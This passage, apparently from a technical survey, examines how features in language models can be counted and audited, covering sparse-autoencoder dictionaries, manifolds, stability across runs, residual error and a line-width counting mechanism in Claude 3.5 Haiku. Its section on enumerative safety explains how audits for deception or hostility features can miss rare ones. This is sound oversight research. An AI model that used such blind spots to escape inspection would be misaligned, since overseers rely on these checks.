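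No fixed ratio converts the count in one row into the count in another. A feature with only one value, such as "this text is in Arabic script", counts as one whichever unit we use, so a network with 1,000 such features has 1,000 directions. A network with 1,000 features like the weekday has 7,000 named directions, 2,000 axes or 1,000 circles. To convert a count of directions into a count of concepts, we would already have to know the shape of every feature.

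### How many subspaces fit

The size of the activation space limits how many features it can hold, and Engels and colleagues worked out how this limit changes when features are subspaces. Suppose each feature occupies a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional activation space, and any two subspaces are nearly orthogonal, with dot products of at most $\delta$. The largest number of subspaces that fit, $F$, then lies between two bounds:

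$$\frac{1}{k}\, e^{C_1 d\,\delta^2/k^2} \;\le\; F \;\le\; e^{C_2 (d-k)\,\delta^2 \ln(1/\delta)}$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. (The upper bound is the one their proof arrives at. The theorem as printed has a slightly different exponent.)

The proof of the lower bound starts with a large set of nearly orthogonal vectors and puts them into groups of $k$. A unit vector in the span of one group can combine all $k$ members, so small overlaps between individual vectors can add up to an overlap about $k$ times as large between groups. The overlaps between the original vectors therefore have to be about $k$ times smaller. The number of such vectors depends exponentially on $\delta^2$, which is where the $k^2$ comes from. The upper bound uses the fact that each subspace contains many nearly orthogonal vectors, and the vectors from all the subspaces have to fit into the same space.

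The lower and upper bounds are very far apart. Suppose $\delta$ is small and the method behind the lower bound guarantees room for a trillion ($10^{12}$) single directions. For planes, the same method divides the exponent by about four, so it guarantees only a thousand vectors, or 500 planes. The upper bound is nearly the same for planes as for directions. Engels and colleagues note that if the lower bound were close to the truth, there would be strong pressure on networks to give each feature as few dimensions as possible.

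The bound is probably loose, because its proof assumes the worst case, in which all the small overlaps between two groups reinforce each other. Random planes overlap much less. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest dot product between unit vectors of two random planes averages less than $2\sqrt{2/4096} \approx 0.04$, and much larger values are exponentially rare, as they are for single vectors. The number of planes that fit can therefore grow almost as fast as the number of directions. Packing puts little pressure on a network to avoid low-dimensional features, and we can infer almost nothing from it about how many features a network actually has.

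### Feature splitting as a counting problem

A researcher chooses the number of entries in a dictionary before training. That number could estimate the number of features only if increasing the dictionary's size beyond some point added nothing new. Feature splitting makes this hard to check, because an additional entry may represent something new or part of something a smaller dictionary already represented.

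In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether entries in a larger dictionary hold new information by moving them into a smaller one. An entry is new if it improves the reconstruction, but if the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had the information and now counts it twice. They compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and two for Gemma 2 2B. The larger dictionaries had entries of both kinds, so the smaller ones were missing some information, but less than the difference in size implies.

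Testing every combination of entries would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted them by similarity. In GPT-2, they counted an entry as new if its cosine similarity to every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. In Gemma, the threshold was 0.4. They chose both thresholds by looking at the data, and a different threshold would give a different number of new features.

Some entries in the larger dictionaries each resembled several entries in the smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations of those entries. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can have six entries, one for each colour and shape, and use two for each object, or it can have nine entries for combinations such as "blue square" and use one. With ten colours and ten shapes, the first dictionary needs 20 entries and the second needs 100. The sparsity penalty favours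 the larger dictionary, even though it contains no additional information.

To look for combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the dictionary directions of the first. It broke a direction for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and that researchers should try several sizes for each task.

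If these combinations are molecules of the kind Peng and colleagues describe, the limit on active directions may produce them. There could then still be a definite number of atoms, but we could not infer it from the size of a dictionary.

### Dividing entries between features

Entries that go into dividing one feature more finely are unavailable for others. Michaud and colleagues borrowed a model from research on how neural networks improve with size to work out when this matters. They assume that each dictionary entry serves only one feature and that the features' subspaces are perpendicular. Real dictionaries violate both assumptions to some extent, as the authors acknowledge, but with them the average loss splits into one term per feature:

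$$\text{loss} = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is present, $n_i$ is the number of dictionary entries allocated to it, $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains when it is present, and $N$ is the size of the dictionary.

If every feature has a single value, a dictionary needs only one entry for each. The best dictionary with $N$ entries then covers the $N$ most common features, so doubling its size doubles the number of features it finds. If the feature of rank $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the features the dictionary misses contribute a loss proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$.

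Now suppose every feature is a manifold, and that tiling it more finely keeps reducing its loss as $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$. In the best allocation, one more entry must be worth the same to every feature, since otherwise moving an entry would reduce the total loss. The value of one more entry is about $p_i\,\beta\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. Setting this equal for all features gives

$$n_i = \kappa\, i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

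where $\kappa$ is the number of entries for the most common feature. The dictionary stops finding features at the rank $D$ where $n_i$ falls to one, so $D = \kappa^{1/\gamma}$. The size of the dictionary is $N = \kappa \sum_{i \le D} i^{-\gamma}$, and the behaviour of this sum depends on which exponent is larger:

- **If $\beta < \alpha$,** then $\gamma > 1$ and the sum approaches a constant. Therefore $\kappa$ grows in proportion to $N$, and the number of features found grows only as $D \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. The loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$.
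- **If $\beta > \alpha$,** then $\gamma < 1$ and the sum grows as $D^{1-\gamma}$. Since $\kappa = D^{\gamma}$, the product is proportional to $D$, so the number of features found keeps pace with $N$. The loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

For example, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$ give an exponent of $1.2/1.5 = 0.8$, so a dictionary a hundred times larger finds about $100^{0.8} \approx 40$ times as many features. Under these formulas, a dictionary with 100,000 entries uses about 24,600 of them on the most common feature and finds only about 3,300 features in total.

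A single manifold can be enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with $\alpha = 0.5$ in which only the most common feature was a manifold and each of the others had a single value. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary with 100 million entries found 3 million features. The other 97 million entries tiled the manifold.

### Whether real dictionaries do this

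Whether finer tiling helps depends on the shape of the manifold, although the simulation assumes that it always does. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss could keep falling slowly on the surfaces of spheres, where every point is the same distance from zero. Higher-dimensional spheres had room for at least 10,000 entries, with $\beta$ around 0.05 for spheres of dimension six to eight. When the researchers let the distance from zero vary between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about two entries per dimension, the same ratio as in Dalili and Mahdavi's TopK experiment.

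Michaud and colleagues consider the second case more realistic because features in language models vary in intensity, and they call it probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling. The weekday clusters in GPT-2 do form a cone rather than a circle of fixed radius. However, the researchers are unsure what happens if a manifold ripples through many dimensions, as the curves for months and years seem to.

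The value of $\alpha$ in real models is also uncertain. In two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the frequency of the entries fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 on a log-log plot. Michaud and colleagues took these slopes to mean that $\alpha$ is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative and put the dictionaries in the harmless regime, at least over the ranks they measured. Both readings also depend on the disputed assumption that entries correspond one to one with features.

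A more direct check is to look for nearly parallel entries. On a circle, 24 evenly spaced directions are 15 degrees apart, which is a cosine similarity of 0.97. Some of the Gemma dictionaries had between 10 and 100 entries with a neighbour closer than that. In the one that Michaud and colleagues examined, these neighbours never activated on 250 million tokens of text. So there is no sign of millions of entries crowding onto a few curves, though a manifold with many dimensions could hold many entries that are further apart. In the image model InceptionV1, many more entries had nearly parallel neighbours, but these may be duplicates.

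In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly reconstruction error falls in each layer as the dictionary gets wider, using 844 published dictionaries covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. If the error is proportional to $N^{-a}$, where $N$ is the dictionary's width, the slope is the exponent $a$. Five sixths of the way through the models, the slope was about 0.15, so a dictionary a hundred times wider has about half the error. The slope was lower in the middle and final layers.

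The layers' geometry predicted these differences well. In the larger model, a measure of how far the activations curve away from a flat approximation explained 93% of the variation in slope across layers, and intrinsic dimension alone explained 81%. Geometry changes with depth, so the researchers also predicted the slopes for blocks of neighbouring layers left out of the fit. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together still explained 83% of the variation in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one, better than any formula based on depth alone.

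Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial manifolds, choosing dimension and curvature independently to separate their effects. For manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained more of the variation in the error that remained at the largest width, 51% against 23% for dimension. The autoencoders reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly. This is expected if a flat manifold needs two entries per dimension, because no manifold had more than 16 dimensions and the autoencoders could use 32 entries at a time.

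This is good evidence that the shape of the activations limits how much widening a dictionary reduces its error, but it does not settle how many features wider dictionaries find. The measurements cover all the activations at a layer, which mix many features, rather than the manifold of any one feature. And in Michaud and colleagues' model, a slope of 0.15 could be either $\alpha$ or $\beta$, so the loss curve looks the same whether the additional entries find new features or subdivide old ones. Zaher and colleagues also caution that the published dictionaries had different amounts of training at different widths, and that they cannot say whether the remaining error would persist in an infinitely wide dictionary.

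### The same data, a different list

Two people counting the same things should get the same list as well as the same total. Yet two dictionaries whose training differs only in its random starting point often contain different features. Bhalla and colleagues point out that manifolds would make such disagreement natural, because many sets of axes and many tilings describe the same curve equally well.

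Gerasimov and colleagues measured the disagreement by training 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 directions and 64 active at a time, on the same GPT-2 activations. They counted a direction as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, directions reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but the rate varied widely between directions. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

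The unstable directions were active less often than the stable ones, and removing them damaged the reconstruction much less, even when four times as many were removed. Written descriptions of unstable directions mentioned substrings, such as fragments of words, 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable directions. The unstable share fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

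The unstable directions had an effective rank of about 60% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The main subspace of the unstable directions in one run also accounted for those in a second run almost as well as the second run's own subspace did. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Different runs almost always recovered the other 80, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs agreed better on the subspace than on the individual directions.

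However, small planes probably don't explain most of the instability in GPT-2. When directions from two runs tile a flat circle, they match at a threshold of 0.7 even if the tilings are shifted and each run has only four evenly spaced directions, so they would count as stable. Unlike a plane, a shared region of more than 450 dimensions has enough room for directions from different runs to fall below this threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that their mechanism explains every unstable direction.

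The number of stable features, meaning those that reappear, also depends partly on choices made before training the autoencoder. When the limit on active directions rose from 32 to 80, the stable share fell from 62% to 50%. An older design with a penalty on strengths had 81% stable directions and almost no unstable ones, but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

### Crowded directions and more data

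In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that more crowded directions tend to be more stable. They had expected the opposite, as one would if instability came from interchangeable directions within a shared region. They trained dictionaries of 8,192 directions on Pythia-70m, a small language model, from three random starts, and measured crowding as a direction's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable direction, the stable one was more crowded 82% of the time. Activation frequency, the obvious predictor, identified the stable one only 61% of the time.

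Lim and colleagues tested whether crowding merely makes false matches easier to find by comparing when the matched directions were active. The median correlation between a stable direction and its best match in another run was 0.90, while for the second-best match it was at most 0.03. In the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, the correlation with the best match was 0.95. If each run had divided a curve at arbitrary points, some matched directions would have shared only about half of their inputs. The boundaries between crowded directions therefore seem to fall in nearly the same places in each run.

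Lim and colleagues present this as evidence against the shared-subspace explanation. But they measured the correlations only for stable directions, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues used shared subspaces to explain the unstable ones. Both could be right, because a dictionary may contain tight families of directions that each recur in every run, along with other directions that vary between runs but occupy the same region. In both studies, every run also used the training data in the same order, which may make the boundaries agree more than they otherwise would.

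Agreement also takes more data than good reconstruction does. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. They matched entries one to one, and counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity above 0.7 to those of the same reference entry. These are the results for one type of autoencoder, BatchTopK, on Gemma 2 2B:

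| Training activations | Encoder and decoder pick the same match | Shared entries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

By 25 million activations, the dictionaries reconstructed the model's states nearly as well as the reference, but most of their entries were not yet the same as the reference's. Looser matches can be misleading. In one moderately similar pair from another type of autoencoder, the entry from the small run responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

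Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two such dictionaries converge on the same entries if there is enough data, training succeeds, and the dictionary is identifiable, meaning that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same directions, apart from their order. A flat circle with evenly spread points violates the last condition, because rotating a tiling gives another that is just as good. More data would then help each run describe the circle better without making the runs agree. The rising numbers in the table suggest that much of the disagreement at small budgets has a simpler cause than non-identifiability, but they don't show how far the disagreement would fall with unlimited data.

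### Where one subspace ends

Subspaces seem better suited to counting than directions because they don't depend on a choice of axes. Two runs can use different directions for the weekday plane and still describe the same plane. But counting planes also requires deciding where one ends and the next begins, and the reproducible region in GPT-2 provides no such boundaries. That single region has several hundred dimensions and may contain hundreds of small features or none.

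The number of subspaces can depend on a setting, as in the clustering by Engels and colleagues. In Mistral 7B, a low similarity threshold put all the directions in one group, and a high threshold left each direction on its own. For GPT-2, they fixed the number of groups in advance. Dictionaries of blocks have the same limitation, since the researcher sets both the number of blocks and their width. One of Dalili and Mahdavi's blocks held days, months, years and seasons together, which we could count as one subspace or four.

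The total number of dimensions depends less on how we group features. If the weekday plane and the month plane are independent, they span four dimensions whether we call them one feature or two. The total stays the same for a few features at a time, but not for a whole network in superposition. There, the dimensions of the separate features add up to more than the activation space has, while a single feature that merges them all has at most as many dimensions as the space.

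Still, the boundaries of a subspace are less arbitrary than the axes within it, because evidence can support them. For example, the weekday plane and the month plane may vary independently, appear in different texts or feed different computations. The weekday group in Mistral 7B also persisted across a fairly wide range of thresholds. The missing experiment is to train block dictionaries from many random starts and check whether the same small subspaces return with the same boundaries. Gerasimov and colleagues compared a small subspace across runs only in their artificial data. In GPT-2, they compared large subspaces that pooled many directions.

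## What a complete list of features would be

The number of features matters most to someone who wants to check all of them. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed that one could become confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people by listing all its features and confirming that none contributes to such behaviour. This aim is called enumerative safety, a name that the essay *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* credits to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda.

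Ordinary testing measures how a model behaves on average over some set of inputs, but a claim that it will never lie covers every input. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, suggested that a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over" for such claims, though he called the idea vague and highly speculative. It has three requirements:

- The list is finite and short enough to work through.
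- Someone can inspect each entry and judge whether it is harmful.
- There is a way to know that nothing is missing.

The critical essay mainly attacks the requirement that someone can judge each entry, arguing that no feature is dangerous in itself. A feature for guns might only mean that a model can recognise a dangerous gun, and a dangerous ability like awareness of its own situation may consist of harmless parts, such as knowing the date. Elhage and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They expected any model that knows about the world to represent deception, so they suggested showing that its deception features play no part in certain computations. But that requires checking the connections between features as well as the features themselves, and 13 million features form more than 80 trillion pairs. The critical essay's author later became more optimistic about interpretability, mainly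 because of sparse autoencoders.

Explaining the entries in detail also takes prohibitive resources, according to *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which notes that safety concepts are rare in the data. Some researchers now want to set aside ambitious goals such as a complete list of features and judge interpretability by its measurable benefits for safety. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this favours work that outperforms simpler methods over work that produces understanding.

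### Features too rare to find

In notes that Anthropic published in July 2024, Chris Olah estimated how many features a very large dictionary leaves out. The dictionary had 13 million features from Claude, Anthropic's language model, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah assumed at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. He called the missing features a kind of "dark matter". They might be the vast majority of all features and too rare for any current method to find.

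This extrapolates from a few examples and assumes that each place has its own feature. A model could instead represent an intersection by combining features for two streets. It could also place intersections on an internal map, as the small network of Prieto and colleagues did with US cities. One two-dimensional feature would then replace thousands of entries, though the model would still have to store the names of the coffee shops somehow.

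The argument about rarity is harder to avoid. The recovery principle in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* guarantees recovery of common features first, and in Michaud and colleagues' allocation model, tiling a common manifold can further delay the recovery of rare features.

### What smaller dictionaries miss

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). When they moved entries between dictionaries, they also measured how incomplete the smaller ones are. Of the 1,536 entries in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. Adding those 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its squared error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error was 18% lower than the smaller one's original error, so the new entries account for roughly half of the improvement, and the rest comes from representing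 the same information better.

One of the new entries was active on the phrase "make sure". The most similar entries in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The smaller dictionary's error was 3.29 on text where this entry was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error differed less, at 2.52 where the entry was active and 2.23 elsewhere.

Differences between training runs may explain some of the 43% of entries that count as new, but only about 6% of entries had no counterpart between dictionaries of the same size. The error also kept falling up to the largest dictionary, from 1.21 with 49,152 entries to 1.14 with 98,304, although part of the decline could come from splitting old features more finely.

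The evidence that entries are not atomic is more mixed. Leask and colleagues' second autoencoder, which broke up the Einstein direction, approximated 49,152 directions using 2,304 parts, with about four parts for each direction. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the correct entry from five options 73% of the time, so the parts are informative. But they explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

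### What the residual contains

The residual, the part of an activation that a dictionary fails to rebuild, can matter a great deal. When Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also found that reconstruction error seems to level off above zero as dictionaries grow.

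Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated what is in the residual. They suppose that it has three parts:

$$\text{residual} = \text{missing features} + \text{dense part} + \text{introduced error}$$

The missing features are those the dictionary has not learned. The dense part is anything in the activation, such as noise, that is not a sparse sum of features. The introduced error comes from the autoencoder getting the features it has learned slightly wrong.

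Their first test is whether a dot product with the activation can predict the squared size of the residual. Suppose a network has three perpendicular features, with strengths 1, 2 and 3 when present, and the dictionary lacks the third. The squared residual is 9 when the third feature is present and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the activation's third coordinate by 3 gives these values. A residual made of missing features should therefore have a predictable size.

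Engels, Smith and Tegmark collected about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest. Across the dictionaries, a dot product explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the residual's squared size. They then fitted a linear map from the activation to the whole residual, which explained 15% to 72% of its variance. They call the part this map predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error".

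The linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if it consists largely of features that larger dictionaries learn. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant for a given number of active directions. If that continues, adding entries will never make the reconstruction complete. A better procedure for choosing strengths reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Large and small dictionaries also had their largest errors on mostly the same tokens.

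To check whether linear and nonlinear error differ in content, Engels, Smith and Tegmark trained a new autoencoder on each and found small differences. The one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and descriptions of its entries were about five percentage points less accurate. The decomposition worked well on artificial activations built from real dictionary directions but failed on sums of random vectors, so the labels for the two parts of the residual are plausible but not established.

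The split into linear and nonlinear error also doesn't separate single directions from manifolds. If a dictionary omits the weekday plane, a linear map can recover the missing part by projecting the activation onto that plane, so the entire omission counts as linear error. But if eight evenly spaced directions tile a flat circle and the autoencoder uses one at a time, about 5% of the variance is left over. The best linear map predicts only about 5% of that remainder, so nearly all of the error from tiling is nonlinear.

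Tiling could therefore contribute to the constant nonlinear error, but only if larger dictionaries use their extra entries elsewhere. If they instead placed sixteen directions on the same circle, the leftover variance would fall from 5% to 1.3%.

### Good reconstruction with missing meanings

Olah's dark matter and the residual are different quantities. Missing a feature that appears on one token in a billion adds almost nothing to the average error, so a dictionary could explain 99.99% of the variance and still lack most of the features. A large residual could also be mostly noise. In September 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* still listed dark matter among the documented failures of recovery methods.

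A dictionary is complete in reconstruction if it rebuilds every activation to within a small error. It is complete in meaning if every property that the network represents has an entry that lets someone tell when the property is present and what its value is. A dictionary can be complete in reconstruction without being complete in meaning. For example, the axes of the activation space rebuild every activation exactly if negative strengths are allowed, but most of them have no single meaning. Enumerative safety needs completeness in meaning, but dictionaries are trained mostly for reconstruction.

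Experiments where the true features are known show the same gap. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data in which some features occur only when others do. The autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all the features. The typical learned direction had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 to the closest true feature, while a match required 0.95, and the codes had about ten times as many active entries as the true ones. The runs covered only 10 of the 165 planned combinations of settings, so other settings might work better.

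Reconstruction quality doesn't show which entries a network uses either. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) describes a dictionary of 8,192 entries that left only 3.2% of the variance unexplained. Some entries seemed to represent a mechanism the researchers had already found in the model. All 15 dictionary directions tested changed the model's output more than a random direction of the same size. But how well they worked depended on the dictionary, and reconstruction error didn't predict which ones would work well.

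Even scores meant to measure whether features are meaningful can mislead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random initial values during training, but which scored close to fully trained autoencoders on several tests of interpretability and control.

A dictionary can also be optimal for its training objective and still omit a feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that an optimal dictionary must meet. These conditions allow the dictionary to leave a feature in the residual if that feature varies widely while the dictionary's entries are inactive. In dictionaries trained on web text, the clearest violations of these conditions appeared on computer code. Entries that represented formatting or byte-level information in web text responded to whitespace in code, which suggests that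 the dictionaries lacked entries useful for code. A list adequate for one kind of text can therefore be incomplete for another.

### Completeness for each unit

What counts as a complete list depends on the unit:

| Unit | What the list contains | What someone has to inspect | What can be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Entries | The meaning of each entry | An entry |
| Subspace | Entries, with a dimension for each | The meaning of positions in each subspace | An entry or a dimension |
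| Manifold | Entries, with a shape and range for each | Every value on each surface | An entry, a dimension or a stretch of values |

If features are directions, a complete list has an entry for every feature. Each direction is supposed to have one meaning, so inspecting each entry once is enough in principle.

A list of subspaces can cover every concept and still be incomplete if some of the subspaces have too few dimensions. For example, the group for expressions of time that Dalili and Mahdavi found in GPT-2 has too few dimensions to capture everything the model represents about time. A safety check needs more than the fact that the network represents time.

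Every value on a manifold has to be checked, because one stretch may be harmful while the rest is harmless. Larger units shorten the list, since a curve that would otherwise appear as dozens of overlapping, nearly duplicate features needs only one entry. Olah had hoped for something similar from feature families, which are groups of analogous features that differ in some variable such as orientation. He compared them to the structure that makes a large database understandable. But each manifold on the shorter list contains infinitely many values, so the list's length no longer measures the work of inspecting it.

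Checking infinitely many values is possible if the effect of a value changes gradually. Let $h(p)$ be the probability of a harmful reply when the network's state is at point $p$ of the manifold, with everything else held fixed. Suppose that $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that every point is within distance $r$ of one of the checked points $p_j$. Then

$$h(p) \le \max_j h(p_j) + Lr \quad \text{for every } p \text{ on the manifold}$$

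For example, if $L = 0.5$ and every value is within 0.1 of a checked point, the harm at any unchecked point is at most 0.05 above the worst harm found. A circle of radius 1 needs 32 evenly spaced checks. The surface of a sphere of radius 1 needs at least 400, and the number grows exponentially with the manifold's intrinsic dimension. These counts cover only one setting of the other features.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows $L$ for a real network, whose behaviour could change abruptly within a small region. Researchers in formal verification, which tries to prove properties of programs and networks, face a related problem with inputs. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) studies how to find all the regions that satisfy a given safety property. Its guarantees are probabilistic, as the title indicates. To do the same for a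 feature manifold, one would first have to find the surface.

### A block for tone of voice

Suppose a language model represents tone of voice in a plane, with coordinates $s(1, z)$. Here $s$ is how clearly a text has a tone, and $z$ runs from 1 for warm, through 0 for neutral, to −1 for hostile. A block dictionary learns the plane as one entry. Most texts are between warm and slightly curt, and only one in 100,000 of the block's activations is hostile.

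A researcher who looks at 10,000 of these activations has a 90% chance of seeing no hostile ones. The researcher would need to look at about 300,000 activations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Looking only at the strongest activations doesn't help, because warm and hostile texts of equal strength are the same distance from zero and the warm ones are far more common. The researcher would probably label the block "politeness" and mark it as harmless.

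If a dictionary of single directions had an entry for hostility, researchers could identify it from a few of the texts that activate it, even if such texts were rare. They would also easily notice its label when searching for dangerous features. But hostility is so rare that the dictionary might have no entry for it, and nothing in the list would prompt anyone to look for one.

The block's positions run from warm to curt, so a researcher can move further in the same direction, set the block to (1, −1), and see what the model writes. This could reveal the hostile end of the range without any hostile texts. However, the data don't show where the range ends. The same method can reach (1, −3), which might never occur in normal use, and an odd reply there would be weak evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour.

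This also works only if the hostile end lies in the plane. Suppose hostile texts also use a third dimension, with a contribution of size 1. Leaving it out adds only 0.00001 to the average squared error over the block's activations. The penalty Dalili and Mahdavi use to shrink unnecessary dimensions would remove the third dimension unless the penalty were extremely small. The block would then reconstruct tone almost perfectly on average, but setting it to (1, −1) would produce only part of the model's hostile behavior.

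Researchers can reduce this risk by collecting rare texts. Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that dictionaries trained on ordinary text generally lacked good entries for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chats had them. For the tone block, adding hostile conversations to the training data would make the third dimension worth keeping and would show where the hostile values lie. But researchers have to think of hostility before they can collect examples of it, and Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list partly to catch dangers nobody had thought of.

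## Whether the larger units are still simple

Replacing a long list of directions with a short list of planes or curves helps only if each entry is still easy to use. Single directions are easy to use in five ways, and the larger units keep only some of them:

| Single directions | Subspaces | Curved manifolds |
|---|---|---|
| Features add up | Yes | Yes |
| One dot product reads a feature | No, it takes one per dimension | No, it also takes a nonlinear step |
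| One number describes a feature | No, it takes one per dimension | Partly: a curve needs a position and a strength |
| The strongest examples are enough for a label | Partly: they show the topic but not every value | Partly, for the same reason |
| Adding a fixed vector steers the model | Partly: the effect depends on the starting point | No, a straight push leaves the curve |

Addition still holds whatever the shape of each feature, because it describes how different features combine. It doesn't extend to two values of the same feature. On the weekday circle, for example, adding the vectors for Monday and Wednesday gives a longer vector in Tuesday's direction.

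One dot product is no longer enough because it depends on both the value and its strength. Along the Tuesday direction, Monday at full strength gives the same reading as Tuesday at strength 0.62. Linear readings along two different axes distinguish these cases, but converting the readings into a day takes a nonlinear step, such as computing the angle or finding the nearest point on the curve.

A curve is simpler than the plane around it in one respect. Rotating the plane's axes changes a point's two coordinates but not its distance along the curve. Both units are harder to label than a single direction. The examples that activate a weekday block most strongly would show that it concerns days, but they might all be Mondays and so not show how the block represents the other days.

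Steering changes the most when the unit is a circle instead of a single direction. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.21), which is 1.8 times the normal length and whose direction is closer to Wednesday's than Thursday's was. No single vector moves every day forward by one, but a network can do this by multiplying by a matrix that rotates the circle by 51.4 degrees.

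### Counting the characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, uses rotations of this kind to decide where to break a line of text. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict the line breaks, a model has to count the characters since the last break, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits. It also has to learn how many characters each token contains, because the input doesn't include token lengths.

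In the main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including a space and a full stop, so the model should start a new line. Gurnee and colleagues also rewrapped ordinary prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the correct line breaks with high probability.

They first studied the model with a dictionary of 10 million features and found ten that tracked the character count. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. Usually two were active at once. In this description, the model's estimate of the count consists of which features are active and how strongly.

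The researchers then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. In this description, the estimate is a position on the curve. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gave almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the feature directions, so both descriptions fit the same representation.

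The model also uses this representation. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for a different count, the model changed its prediction of a line break. Removing the subspace made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

The model represents the character count along a curve that bends through six dimensions, which keeps the vectors at similar lengths and still separates the counts. If it stored 150 counts at even spacing along a ray, the last vector would have to be 150 times as long as the first, or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. Using 150 perpendicular directions would avoid this but take up more dimensions than necessary. A linear probe alone would have suggested a single direction, because one dot product explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count.

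### Comparing two counts

The model computes how much room is left by comparing the current count with the line width. The width is stored at earlier line breaks, so the comparison happens in attention heads, which move information between tokens. An attention head multiplies the activations of two tokens by learned matrices and takes the dot product of the results. The larger the dot product, the more information the head moves from the earlier token to the current one.

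Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose matrices turn the curve of character counts until each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. As a simplified example, put count $i$ at angle $\alpha i$ on a circle and width $k$ at angle $\alpha k$. If the head rotates the count by $\alpha\varepsilon$, the dot product is

$$\cos\big(\alpha(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

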